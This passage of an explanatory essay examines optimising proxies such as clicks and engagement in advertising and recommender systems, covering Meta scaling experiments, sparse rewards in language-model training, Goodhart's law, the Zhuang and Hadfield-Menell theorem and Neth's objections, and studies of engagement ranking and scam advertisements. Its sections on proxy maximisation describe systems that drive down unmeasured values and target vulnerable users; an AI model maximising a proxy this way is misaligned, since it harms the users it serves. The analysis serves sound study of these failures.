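Meta has also begun to automate the choice of model size. It runs hundreds of ranking models, and its engineers used to configure each one by hand. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Axia. It trains 16 trial versions of a model, estimates how accuracy and running cost depend on the model's dimensions, and uses the estimates to choose four more versions to train. Over 34 model updates, normalised entropy fell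 by an average of 0.66%, and Meta's main business measures rose by a total of 0.36%. The models had various objectives, and each model's accuracy was averaged over its prediction tasks.

Most of that improvement probably came from extra computing, because the new models had 1.2 to 10 times the computing budget of the ones they replaced. In a controlled comparison on one model, with 20 training runs per method, Axia's best version had a normalised entropy only 0.07% lower than the best of 20 versions spread evenly over the options.

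Predictable scaling also lets engineers reject bad ideas using less computing. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes to two of Meta's models on scaled-down versions that needed 79–88% less computing. Six of the changes to the smaller model had effects larger than random variation, and the scaled-down versions ranked all six correctly. For the larger model, however, the scaled-down versions predicted effects on conversions more accurately than effects on clicks, until the engineers corrected for this with data from earlier training runs.

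A single small run can also mislead. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that adding genre information to a film recommender made it worse in a small run but better in a full one. They therefore fitted a curve to several small runs. Five runs, with the model and its data both cut to between 10% and 50% of full scale, used about 55% as much compute as one full run. The same form of curve fitted their models whether a change helped or harmed them. Some of these models recommended films, so predictable scaling doesn't seem to depend on having clicks as the target.

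### Easy to state, hard to train on

A correct proof, like a win at chess, is easier to define than a click, but it can be much harder to train on because an untrained system may almost never produce one. If a proof takes 20 steps and the system has a one in ten chance of choosing each step correctly, it would complete the proof on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. An untrained advertising system has some successes to learn from, because people click on some advertisements even when it chooses them at random, as Yahoo's visitors did with news articles.

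A click follows from one choice by the system, so it is clear which prediction to adjust. When a chess program wins, the result doesn't show which of its forty or so moves were good, because it may have won despite several mistakes.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and there is a continuous scale from bad to good. Proofs have the first four but not the fifth, because a proof is either correct or not. A click is also all-or-nothing, but Wei points out that averaging many such results produces a continuous score. An advertisement with 15 clicks per 1,000 impressions is doing slightly better than one with 12, and the system can learn from the difference. Averaging can't distinguish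 between two systems that have never completed a proof, because both score zero even if one is slightly better.

This problem is common in training language models with verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check. Such rewards are often less noisy than human opinions, but successes may be rare, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In one popular method, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and is trained towards those that scored above average. If it makes 16 attempts and each has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that all of them fail. They then all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends replacing all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones, which give better attempts a higher score even if they fail.

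*T1* (2026) describes doing this for an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. An automatic check measured exactly whether the agent had completed a task, but many tasks were so hard that the agent completed too few to learn from. The developers had already written a separate check for each requirement of a task, and they began to reward the agent for the number of checks it passed. An attempt that met six requirements out of ten then scored higher than one that met two.

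Partial credit makes a goal easier to train on, but it can also change the goal. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces gets feedback every few moves, but it might take a pawn when it could have won the game. Another option is to keep the exact goal and supply more problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system trained on millions of problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and learned from those. With so many problems, some are likely to be easy enough for the system to solve, and it can learn from these before it tries harder ones.

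### Where clicks are awkward

Even for a company that wants only clicks, old clicks become less useful as training data because what people click on changes. Last year's click-through rate for winter boots, for example, may be a poor guide to this year's. Anil and colleagues contrast this with translation, where a correct answer stays correct for much longer. Google's engineers found that adding more old clicks improved the model less and less, until the gain no longer justified the cost of storage and training. The company therefore has to keep collecting new data.

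Click labels are also noisy. The same person might click on an advertisement one day and ignore it the next, so individual clicks could not be predicted reliably even from the true CTRs. The shoe advertisement's CTR of 1.2% came from only 1,000 impressions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The company would need about 32,000 impressions to measure it to within a tenth of its value. Google can collect that many almost at once, but a small shop might need months.

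Learning whether one person clicked provides little information. A fair coin toss provides one bit, but if an advertisement has a 1% chance of a click, learning whether the person clicked provides an average of only 0.08 bits, about a twelfth as much. The log also doesn't record why someone clicked, whereas an editor can explain what is wrong with a draft and how to fix it. If a runner who needs new shoes and someone who only wondered about the price both click on a shoe advertisement, the log records a 1 for each.

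## When do more clicks stop meaning more of what was wanted?

The shoe company advertises to gain customers who will keep buying from it, and a click is several steps away from that. Suppose 100,000 impressions of its advertisement lead to 1,200 clicks, and 24 of the people who click buy a pair of shoes. Eighteen of them would have bought the shoes anyway, so only six of the purchases are incremental sales. Two of those six people become regular customers. The number of lasting customers is the number of impressions multiplied by four rates:

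100,000 × 1.2% × 2% × 25% × 33% ≈ 2

A system that maximises clicks raises the 1.2% CTR. If the other three rates stay the same, 50% more clicks bring 50% more lasting customers. But those rates describe the people who click now, and the extra clicks come from other people. If a misleading headline attracts 600 more people who are only curious, the advertisement gets 1,800 clicks and still makes 24 sales. The company pays by the click, so its bill rises by half, but it gains no extra customers.

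### From clicks to purchases

Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, has tested how well clicks stand in for purchases. Its product pages include a panel of up to 16 similar products, ranked by a model. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) compares three versions of this model, trained with the same inputs: one to predict clicks, one to predict basket additions, and one to predict orders. Each had three million examples, so the click model did not benefit from clicks being more plentiful.

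The test ran for 12 days from 30 April 2025, with about 1.8 million views of the panel in each of four groups. The fourth group had no ranking model and saw the products in order of similarity, which the company calculates from the products people view in the same visit. Compared with that group, the order model raised the value of sales more than five times as much as the click model did, with slightly fewer clicks.

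The click model did not raise the CTR, apparently because ranking by similarity already captured most of what makes people click. The experiment therefore can't show what a large rise in clicks would do to sales, but it does show that a model learns different things from clicks and from orders. The click model relied more on ratings and how much traffic a product gets, while the order model relied more on recent sales and whether the shopper had looked at the item before.

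These results come from one company over less than two weeks, although Weiss and colleagues report that earlier tests in several countries gave similar results. Weiss and colleagues also found that the click model stopped improving sooner than the others as its training data grew. A large shop may therefore already have as many clicks as its model can use. A small shop with few orders might still do better with clicks.

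### From purchases to incremental sales

A system trained on purchases can still waste money, because many people who click on an advertisement and buy something would have bought it anyway. Suppose 10% of a shop's loyal customers buy after seeing an advertisement and 9.9% would buy without it. Among people who have never used the shop, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. A model that predicts purchases will favour the loyal customers because they are ten times as likely to buy after seeing the advertisement, but showing it to newcomers produces five times as many extra sales per person.

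eBay found this pattern in its own advertising on search engines. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of large field experiments in which the company switched off some of its search advertisements and compared the results with places where it left them on. Advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already on the way there, and without the advertisement can click on the free search result.

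On other searches, the advertisements won purchases from new and infrequent customers. But most of the spending went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought as much without the advertisements, so the average return was negative. Overall, Blake and colleagues found that returns were a fraction of earlier estimates made without experiments, which were too high because people who intend to buy are more likely to click.

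Most advertisers would struggle to find out whether they have the same problem. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertising. They measured return on investment, which is the profit from the advertising, after subtracting its cost, as a percentage of that cost. The 95% confidence interval in the typical experiment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between −40% and +60%.

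*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the difficulty using a typical retail campaign. The campaign costs 14 cents per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the campaign has to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents for a healthy return of 25%. The average person spends $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

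With n people in each group, the difference in average sales has a standard error of $75 × √(2/n), or about 10.6 cents for a million people per group. An increase of 35 cents is 3.3 standard errors, so the retailer would almost certainly find that the advertising had some effect. But 35 cents differs from the break-even figure by only 7 cents, or 0.66 standard errors, so the retailer still couldn't tell whether it had made money. To measure the 7-cent difference as reliably as the 35-cent effect, it would need 25 million people in each group.

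Only three of the 25 real experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a return of 10% from breaking even. Lewis and Rao add that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales an advertisement can change by a larger proportion.

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not is much cheaper, but the answer can be badly wrong. If an advertisement costs half a cent per person and each sale brings $30 in profit, the advertisement pays for itself when one person in 6,000 buys because of it. But advertisers choose whom to target, and those people may already be more likely to buy. If they are ten percentage points more likely to buy even without the advertisement, that gap is 600 times the effect the advertiser is trying to measure.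 In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells audience data, called this kind of comparison straightforward and used it to report a 300% improvement.

A whole campaign may yield only one very uncertain estimate of incremental sales, so companies have good reason to keep training on clicks or purchases even when they know neither is what they want.

### From today's revenue to lasting custom

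Companies that sell advertising face a similar problem, since what raises their revenue this week may drive users away later. A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were now more relevant than the results.

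Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, its share of all queries and its revenue per search. A team judged on these measures in a short experiment could have counted the bug as a success. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. If poor results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the same people later cut back to eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17,600. Queries per session is also hard to interpret on its own, since it falls both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions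 per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They still wanted revenue to grow, provided that measures such as sessions per user did not get worse.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred that Bing would have lost users if the bug had stayed, by analogy with a shop that raises its prices, makes more money for a while and then loses customers to competitors. Their experiment did not measure that loss. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) directly measured a long-term effect at Google called "ads blindness", in which people who use its search engine learn to ignore its advertisements.

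An ordinary A/B test can't easily isolate this learning. If one group sees more advertisements than the other, a difference in clicks may come from the extra advertisements or from a change in how people respond to advertisements. Google's engineers ran the test for a long time and then showed both groups the same advertisements. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned during the test.

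This method gives no results until the test is over, so they added a second comparison. Each day they picked a fresh random group of users, who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new one. On that day, the fresh group and the long-term group saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before. The engineers could then follow the learning as it happened. (Google identified users by browser cookies, so strictly speaking these were groups of browsers.)

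They tested ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the curve L(1 − e^(−kt)), where t is time, k is the speed of learning and L is the final change, which could be positive or negative. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the team's full paper, reports that L depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, including how relevant they were and how good the advertiser's page was.

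A drop in people's willingness to click can reverse the result of a short test. If a change brings 5% more clicks at first but makes people 8% less willing to click, clicks end up at 1.05 × 0.92, or about 97%, of their original number. Hohnhold and colleagues report that Google changed its auction in 2011 to take account of each advertisement's long-term effect. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and both users and the business benefited.

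Fewer advertisements are not always better for users, though. In an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine, those shown less prominent advertising used it less, which suggests that they had found some advertisements useful. The long-term effect has to be measured in each case, and Google's studies typically took about three months each.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These gaps tend to grow as a system optimises its proxy harder. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and advertising has examples of all four.

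**Regressional.** A measure usually contains some error, and choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose advertisements have true CTRs that average 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the company gives each one 1,000 impressions. Chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. If the true CTRs and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best of ten advertisements will typically have a measured CTR of about 1.8% and a true CTR of about 1.35%. The best of 1,000 will have a measured CTR of about 2.5%, but a true CTR of only about 1.5%. The more advertisements the company compares, the more it overestimates the winner's CTR. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

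An **extremal** failure occurs when a proxy works well in the usual range but fails outside it. Among ordinary banners with click-through rates between 0.5% and 2%, the ones with more clicks probably interest more people. If a banner on a phone has a rate of 15%, a likelier explanation is that its close button is too small to hit. A system trained only on ordinary banners has no data from which to learn this, and the harder it searches for clicks, the more likely it is to find such a banner.

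Two things may go together only because they have a common cause, so that changing one does not change the other. People who are interested in running are more likely both to click on a shoe advertisement and to buy shoes. If the shoe company enters everyone who clicks into a prize draw, it will get more clicks without making anyone more interested in running. Clicks will then predict less well who is likely to buy.

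In the **adversarial** case, other people may have their own reasons to raise the measure. A website owner who earns money from each click can write a program that clicks on advertisements, and publishers can write clickbait. Both become more profitable as more money depends on clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the well-known story, which may not be true, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

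Random error on its own only slows progress. In the regressional example, the best of 1,000 advertisements was still better than the best of ten. With the other three effects, further optimisation can leave the company worse off than if it had stopped earlier.

### How a proxy can help at first and then do harm

Suppose a copywriter has ten hours to spend on an advertisement. She spends *a* hours making it accurate and *e* hours making it enticing. Its value to the company is √*a* + √*e*, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The company judges her by clicks, which in this example depend only on *e*, so she gradually moves her time from accuracy to enticement.

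| Hours on accuracy (a) | Hours on enticement (e) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Clicks rise from each row to the next, but value rises only until she divides her time equally. Moving a little more time to enticement gains value at a rate of 1/(2√e) and loses it at a rate of 1/(2√a), so it helps only while e is smaller than a. Taking the last hour from accuracy reduces value the most, by 0.84. A company that looked only at the first two rows would conclude that clicks were an excellent proxy for value.

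*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies this problem in general. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and value increases with each. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The model's only assumption about how the system does this is that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value.

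Their first result is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. A copywriter who still spends an hour on accuracy has not maximised clicks, because she could get more by spending that hour on enticement.

One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two start at 7, which gives a value of 16. If the platform maximises revenue and engagement quality together, the value can rise to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality have reached about 7.07 and the other two are at zero. If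 the platform maximises revenue alone, the value ends up at 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states with a value of at least u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Anyone who keeps trading one attribute for another will therefore eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.

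If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce value to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if this happens for every incomplete proxy, the condition must hold. The condition usually holds when people care less about each further gain in an attribute, as the copywriter's company does.

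The condition fails if a trade stays worthwhile no matter how many times it is made. For example, if an hour on enticement were always worth twice as much as an hour on accuracy, the copywriter should spend all ten hours on enticement, and maximising clicks would also maximise value.

### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) agrees that maximising a proxy often does harm but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One objection is that compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the theorem also requires that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Suppose the copywriter starts with two hours on each task and six unused, for a value of 2.83. If the company then pushes her to maximise clicks, she will spend ten hours on enticement and none on accuracy, for a value of 3.16. That is far from the best she could do, but the company is better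 off than when it started, because her time on accuracy can't fall below zero.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If every value were converted to a score between 0 and 1 that kept the outcomes in the same order, the system would make the same choices and the same outcomes would be worse, but the compactness condition would no longer hold.

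He proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some missing attribute is above its lowest level now, and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its lowest level is worse than the present one. If the system settles in a final state, that state must then be worse than the one it started in.

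The copywriter example meets both conditions if she starts with seven hours on accuracy and three on enticement. Her best split is five hours each. If she spends no time on accuracy, the value is at most 3.16, less than the 4.38 she started with. If she starts with two hours on each task, only Minimal Balance holds.

Neth measures the harm in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the highest possible value minus the value after maximising the proxy, which for the copywriter is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. The actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value after maximising the proxy. It is 4.38 − 3.16 = 1.22 if she starts with seven hours on one task and three on the other, but −0.33, a gain, if she starts with two hours on each. The ideal loss is also the most value the company should be willing to give up to find out the true value of her work and maximise that instead.

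His conditions also don't require anyone to put a number on how much better one outcome is than another. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on which outcomes are better than others. But like the original theorem, they describe where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins. The model also leaves out other people's reactions, such as click fraud.

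### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

A proxy is safe if it leaves out nothing that matters, or if the trades it encourages are always worthwhile. When neither is true, as is likely with clicks, it helps to limit how far the missing attributes can fall. If the company requires at least four hours on accuracy, the copywriter will maximise clicks by spending six on enticement. The value is then 4.45, which is better than where she started and very close to the best possible. Bing applied a similar idea when it looked for more revenue without a fall in sessions per user. A limit like this works only for something the company can measure.

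Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy is also safe if the system leaves every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged. If the copywriter begins with three hours on each task and may reassign only her spare time, she will raise enticement to seven hours, and the value will rise from 3.46 to 4.38. In practice, it is hard to make a system leave an attribute unchanged if nobody has listed or measured it.

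Another approach is to change the proxy before it does harm, as YouTube tried to do when it moved from clicks to watch time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the proxy should cover the attributes that currently matter most, and that people should update it as these change. They prove that, in their model, each step then increases value, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The process leads to the best possible outcome if the system also leaves alone the attributes the proxy omits and the proxy always pairs the attribute that matters most with the one that matters least.

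Neth replies that this assumes people can measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of maximising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better one. The company doesn't have to measure value precisely, but it must notice that value is falling and work out whether the system is the cause, which may take a long time if the harm is slow to appear. A company that tested showing more advertisements for only a few days might see its revenue rise, and would have no reason to stop before its users had learned to ignore them.

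## What does optimising for clicks and engagement do to users?

More clicks and longer visits don't always mean that users are getting more of what they want. People also do things they would rather not do, and a log of their behaviour doesn't distinguish those things from the ones they want to do. A company can argue that its users must want what they click on, since nobody forces them to click or stay. Economists call this inference revealed preference, because it assumes that people's choices reveal what they prefer. The inference is often right. For example, someone who buys the same running shoes every year probably likes them.

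*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest sits by a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill. A host who sees only how much people eat can't tell the two cases apart.

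### When longer visits mean a worse service

Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in which each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and the reflective self considers whether the visit is worth the time. The platform tries to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm therefore comes from the platform misjudging what people want, and would occur even if it didn't care about profit.

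The person looks at posts or videos one at a time. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

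The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W, because the person gets nothing from the item and loses the time. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

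expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit in the first place, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9, and nothing on the platform is moreish. A visit then lasts ten items and has a benefit of 5. The table shows what happens if the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
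|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

In this example, the platform can lengthen visits from ten items to fifteen in two ways. If it makes its content interesting for longer, the benefit rises by half, but if it makes the content more moreish, the benefit disappears. An A/B test that measured only visit length would show the same increase for both changes.

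Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the most engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. While any benefit remains, the platform can lengthen visits by making its content slightly more moreish. If the benefit falls below zero, people give up the platform altogether. Its engineers would see engagement rise with every change and then suddenly collapse, with no warning in the data.

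Making content more moreish can also make it better, since a video that is hard to stop watching may be very enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p in the example. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the benefit increases from 5 to 6 and visits lengthen from 10 items to 11. When p rises above 0.5, the benefit falls but visits keep getting longer, reaching about 18.6 items when p is 0.9 and the benefit is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to a point, much as clicks were for the copywriter in the previous section.

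The model also suggests that how often people come back is a better sign of a service's value to them than how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. This fits Bing's decision to judge its experiments partly by sessions per user. However, people in the model keep visiting as long as they get any benefit, so visits can stay steady even when the service has become much worse. Real people may also open an app out of habit or because of a notification, which the model leaves out.

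A more basic question is whether people's preferences on reflection should override their choices in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they should, but acknowledge that one could instead describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Someone who regrets an evening of comedy videos may have enjoyed it and feel only that they should have been working. The assumption is easier to accept when people keep trying to cut down and fail.

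### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how far engagement differs from what users say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds. Twitter's ranking system at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets. In February 2023, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the system chose for each participant and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

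Overall, people slightly preferred the ranking system's tweets over the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

The system's choices were also angrier. Participants judged that the writers expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 standard deviations, and somewhat more sad and anxious, although they also felt happier, by 0.12. (They came away with a lower opinion of their political opponents as well.)

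Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but they couldn't rule out that people follow angry accounts because they like them. Milli and colleagues compared each person's ranked feed with recent tweets from accounts that person had chosen to follow, and also asked about individual tweets. Their results are therefore better evidence that the ranking system was responding to something other than users' considered choices.

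The differences are modest, though, and the study has limitations. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike scrolling past most of them, and people may tell a survey that they want more serious reading than they do. The comparison also doesn't capture the system's long-term effects. If angry tweets get more attention, people may learn to write angrier ones, which will appear in the chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues collected no advertisements, so their results apply to engagement ranking and not directly to systems that maximise advertisement clicks.

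### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates how much of their total time on social media people regret, which asking them about individual posts doesn't show. It uses a randomised experiment that looked at what people did as well as what they said. The researchers paid some participants to use social media less for a limited time. These participants still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

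The experiment also let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, and they reduced their use substantially. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set limits, so at least some of these participants must have expected to spend longer than they wished. Other results suggested that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form.

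Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model of habit and temptation to these results, and used it to calculate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on it, that would be about 37 minutes less. A policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), *Digital addiction*, puts the reduction at about a third and recommends that governments consider measures to help people act on their long-run preferences.

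The 31% estimate depends on the economic model as well as the experiment, because nobody can observe how the same people would behave with perfect self-control. It also implies that more than two-thirds of use has some other cause. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from optimising for engagement. People watched more television than they meant to long before software chose the programmes. To measure how much ranking contributes, researchers would have to compare unwanted use under an engagement-based feed and a simpler one.

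Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers persuaded people to give up social media for a while. Those people did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

### Are people better off without advertisements?

Advertisements take up space and attention, but they can also be useful. A runner might find a shoe that suits her better than her old pair, and a system that predicts clicks is more likely to show it to her than to someone who never runs. This fits the search engine experiment in the previous section, in which people who saw less prominent advertising used it less.

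For years, Facebook has withheld advertisements from the news feeds of a small random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used this group to test whether advertisements make the service less valuable to users. It measured how much money each of 53,166 participants would need to give up Facebook for a month, using a method that rewards honest answers. If advertisements were a serious nuisance, people who saw them should have been willing to give up Facebook for less money than people who did not.

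The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The median valuation of Facebook was $31.95 a month, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference of $3.18, so they could rule out that advertisements reduce the median value by more than 10%. They suggest that either users don't mind advertisements much or benefits such as finding new products make up for the annoyance.

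In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, slides on the same experiment, Collis also reports that people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not. The group without advertisements therefore spent about 10% more time there, but did not value Facebook significantly more. This would be expected if extra time is a poor measure of extra value, but the evidence is weak because a 10% difference in valuation would have been about $3, which is at the limit of what the experiment could detect.

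Carnegie Mellon University (2024) mentions two other limitations. More than half of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the group without advertisements still saw a few. The experiment also compared only having advertisements with having almost none. Comparing a system that maximises clicks with one that pursues some other goal would test the effects of the click objective more directly.

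A median is also a poor measure of rare but serious harm. If one user in a thousand lost their savings to a fraudulent advertisement, the median valuation of Facebook would hardly move. Some victims might even value Facebook as much as before, since they could still want to use it to keep in touch with friends.

### Scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the report, part of a prize-winning series. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

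According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are also likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalises advertisements to users' interests. A system trained on clicks will probably do this unless somebody prevents it, because it uses past clicks to predict future ones.

The simple auction described earlier shows how this could work. Suppose a fraudulent investment scheme bids $2 per click and the shoe company bids $1. The shoe advertisement has a predicted CTR of 1.2%, so it scores 1.2 cents. For most people, the model predicts a CTR of 0.4% for the scam, which scores 0.8 cents and loses. For somebody who clicked on a similar scam last week, the model might predict 1.5%. The scam then scores 3 cents and wins, so the system shows it to the people most likely to fall for it, even though nobody designed the system to target them.

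Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned those rated at least 95% likely. Suspected fraudsters below that level had to pay more to win an auction, which made scams less competitive, but an advertiser rated 90% likely to be committing fraud could still stay on the platform. In the example, a penalty that halved the scam's score would still leave it at 1.5 cents, enough to beat the shoe company for the person who had clicked before.

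Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to provide a corrected figure. He also said that in tests the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

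Stronger enforcement would have cost more. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Reuters reported in a December 2025 follow-up that when Meta cracked down on its advertisers in China, scams and other banned advertisements fell from 19% of its Chinese revenue to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team behind the crackdown, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

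The revenue figures are internal estimates, and Meta disputes the most important one. But the Chinese case suggests that the number of scams depended a good deal on how hard Meta tried to remove them. Although a click objective makes scams profitable to show, the company still decides how many to allow.

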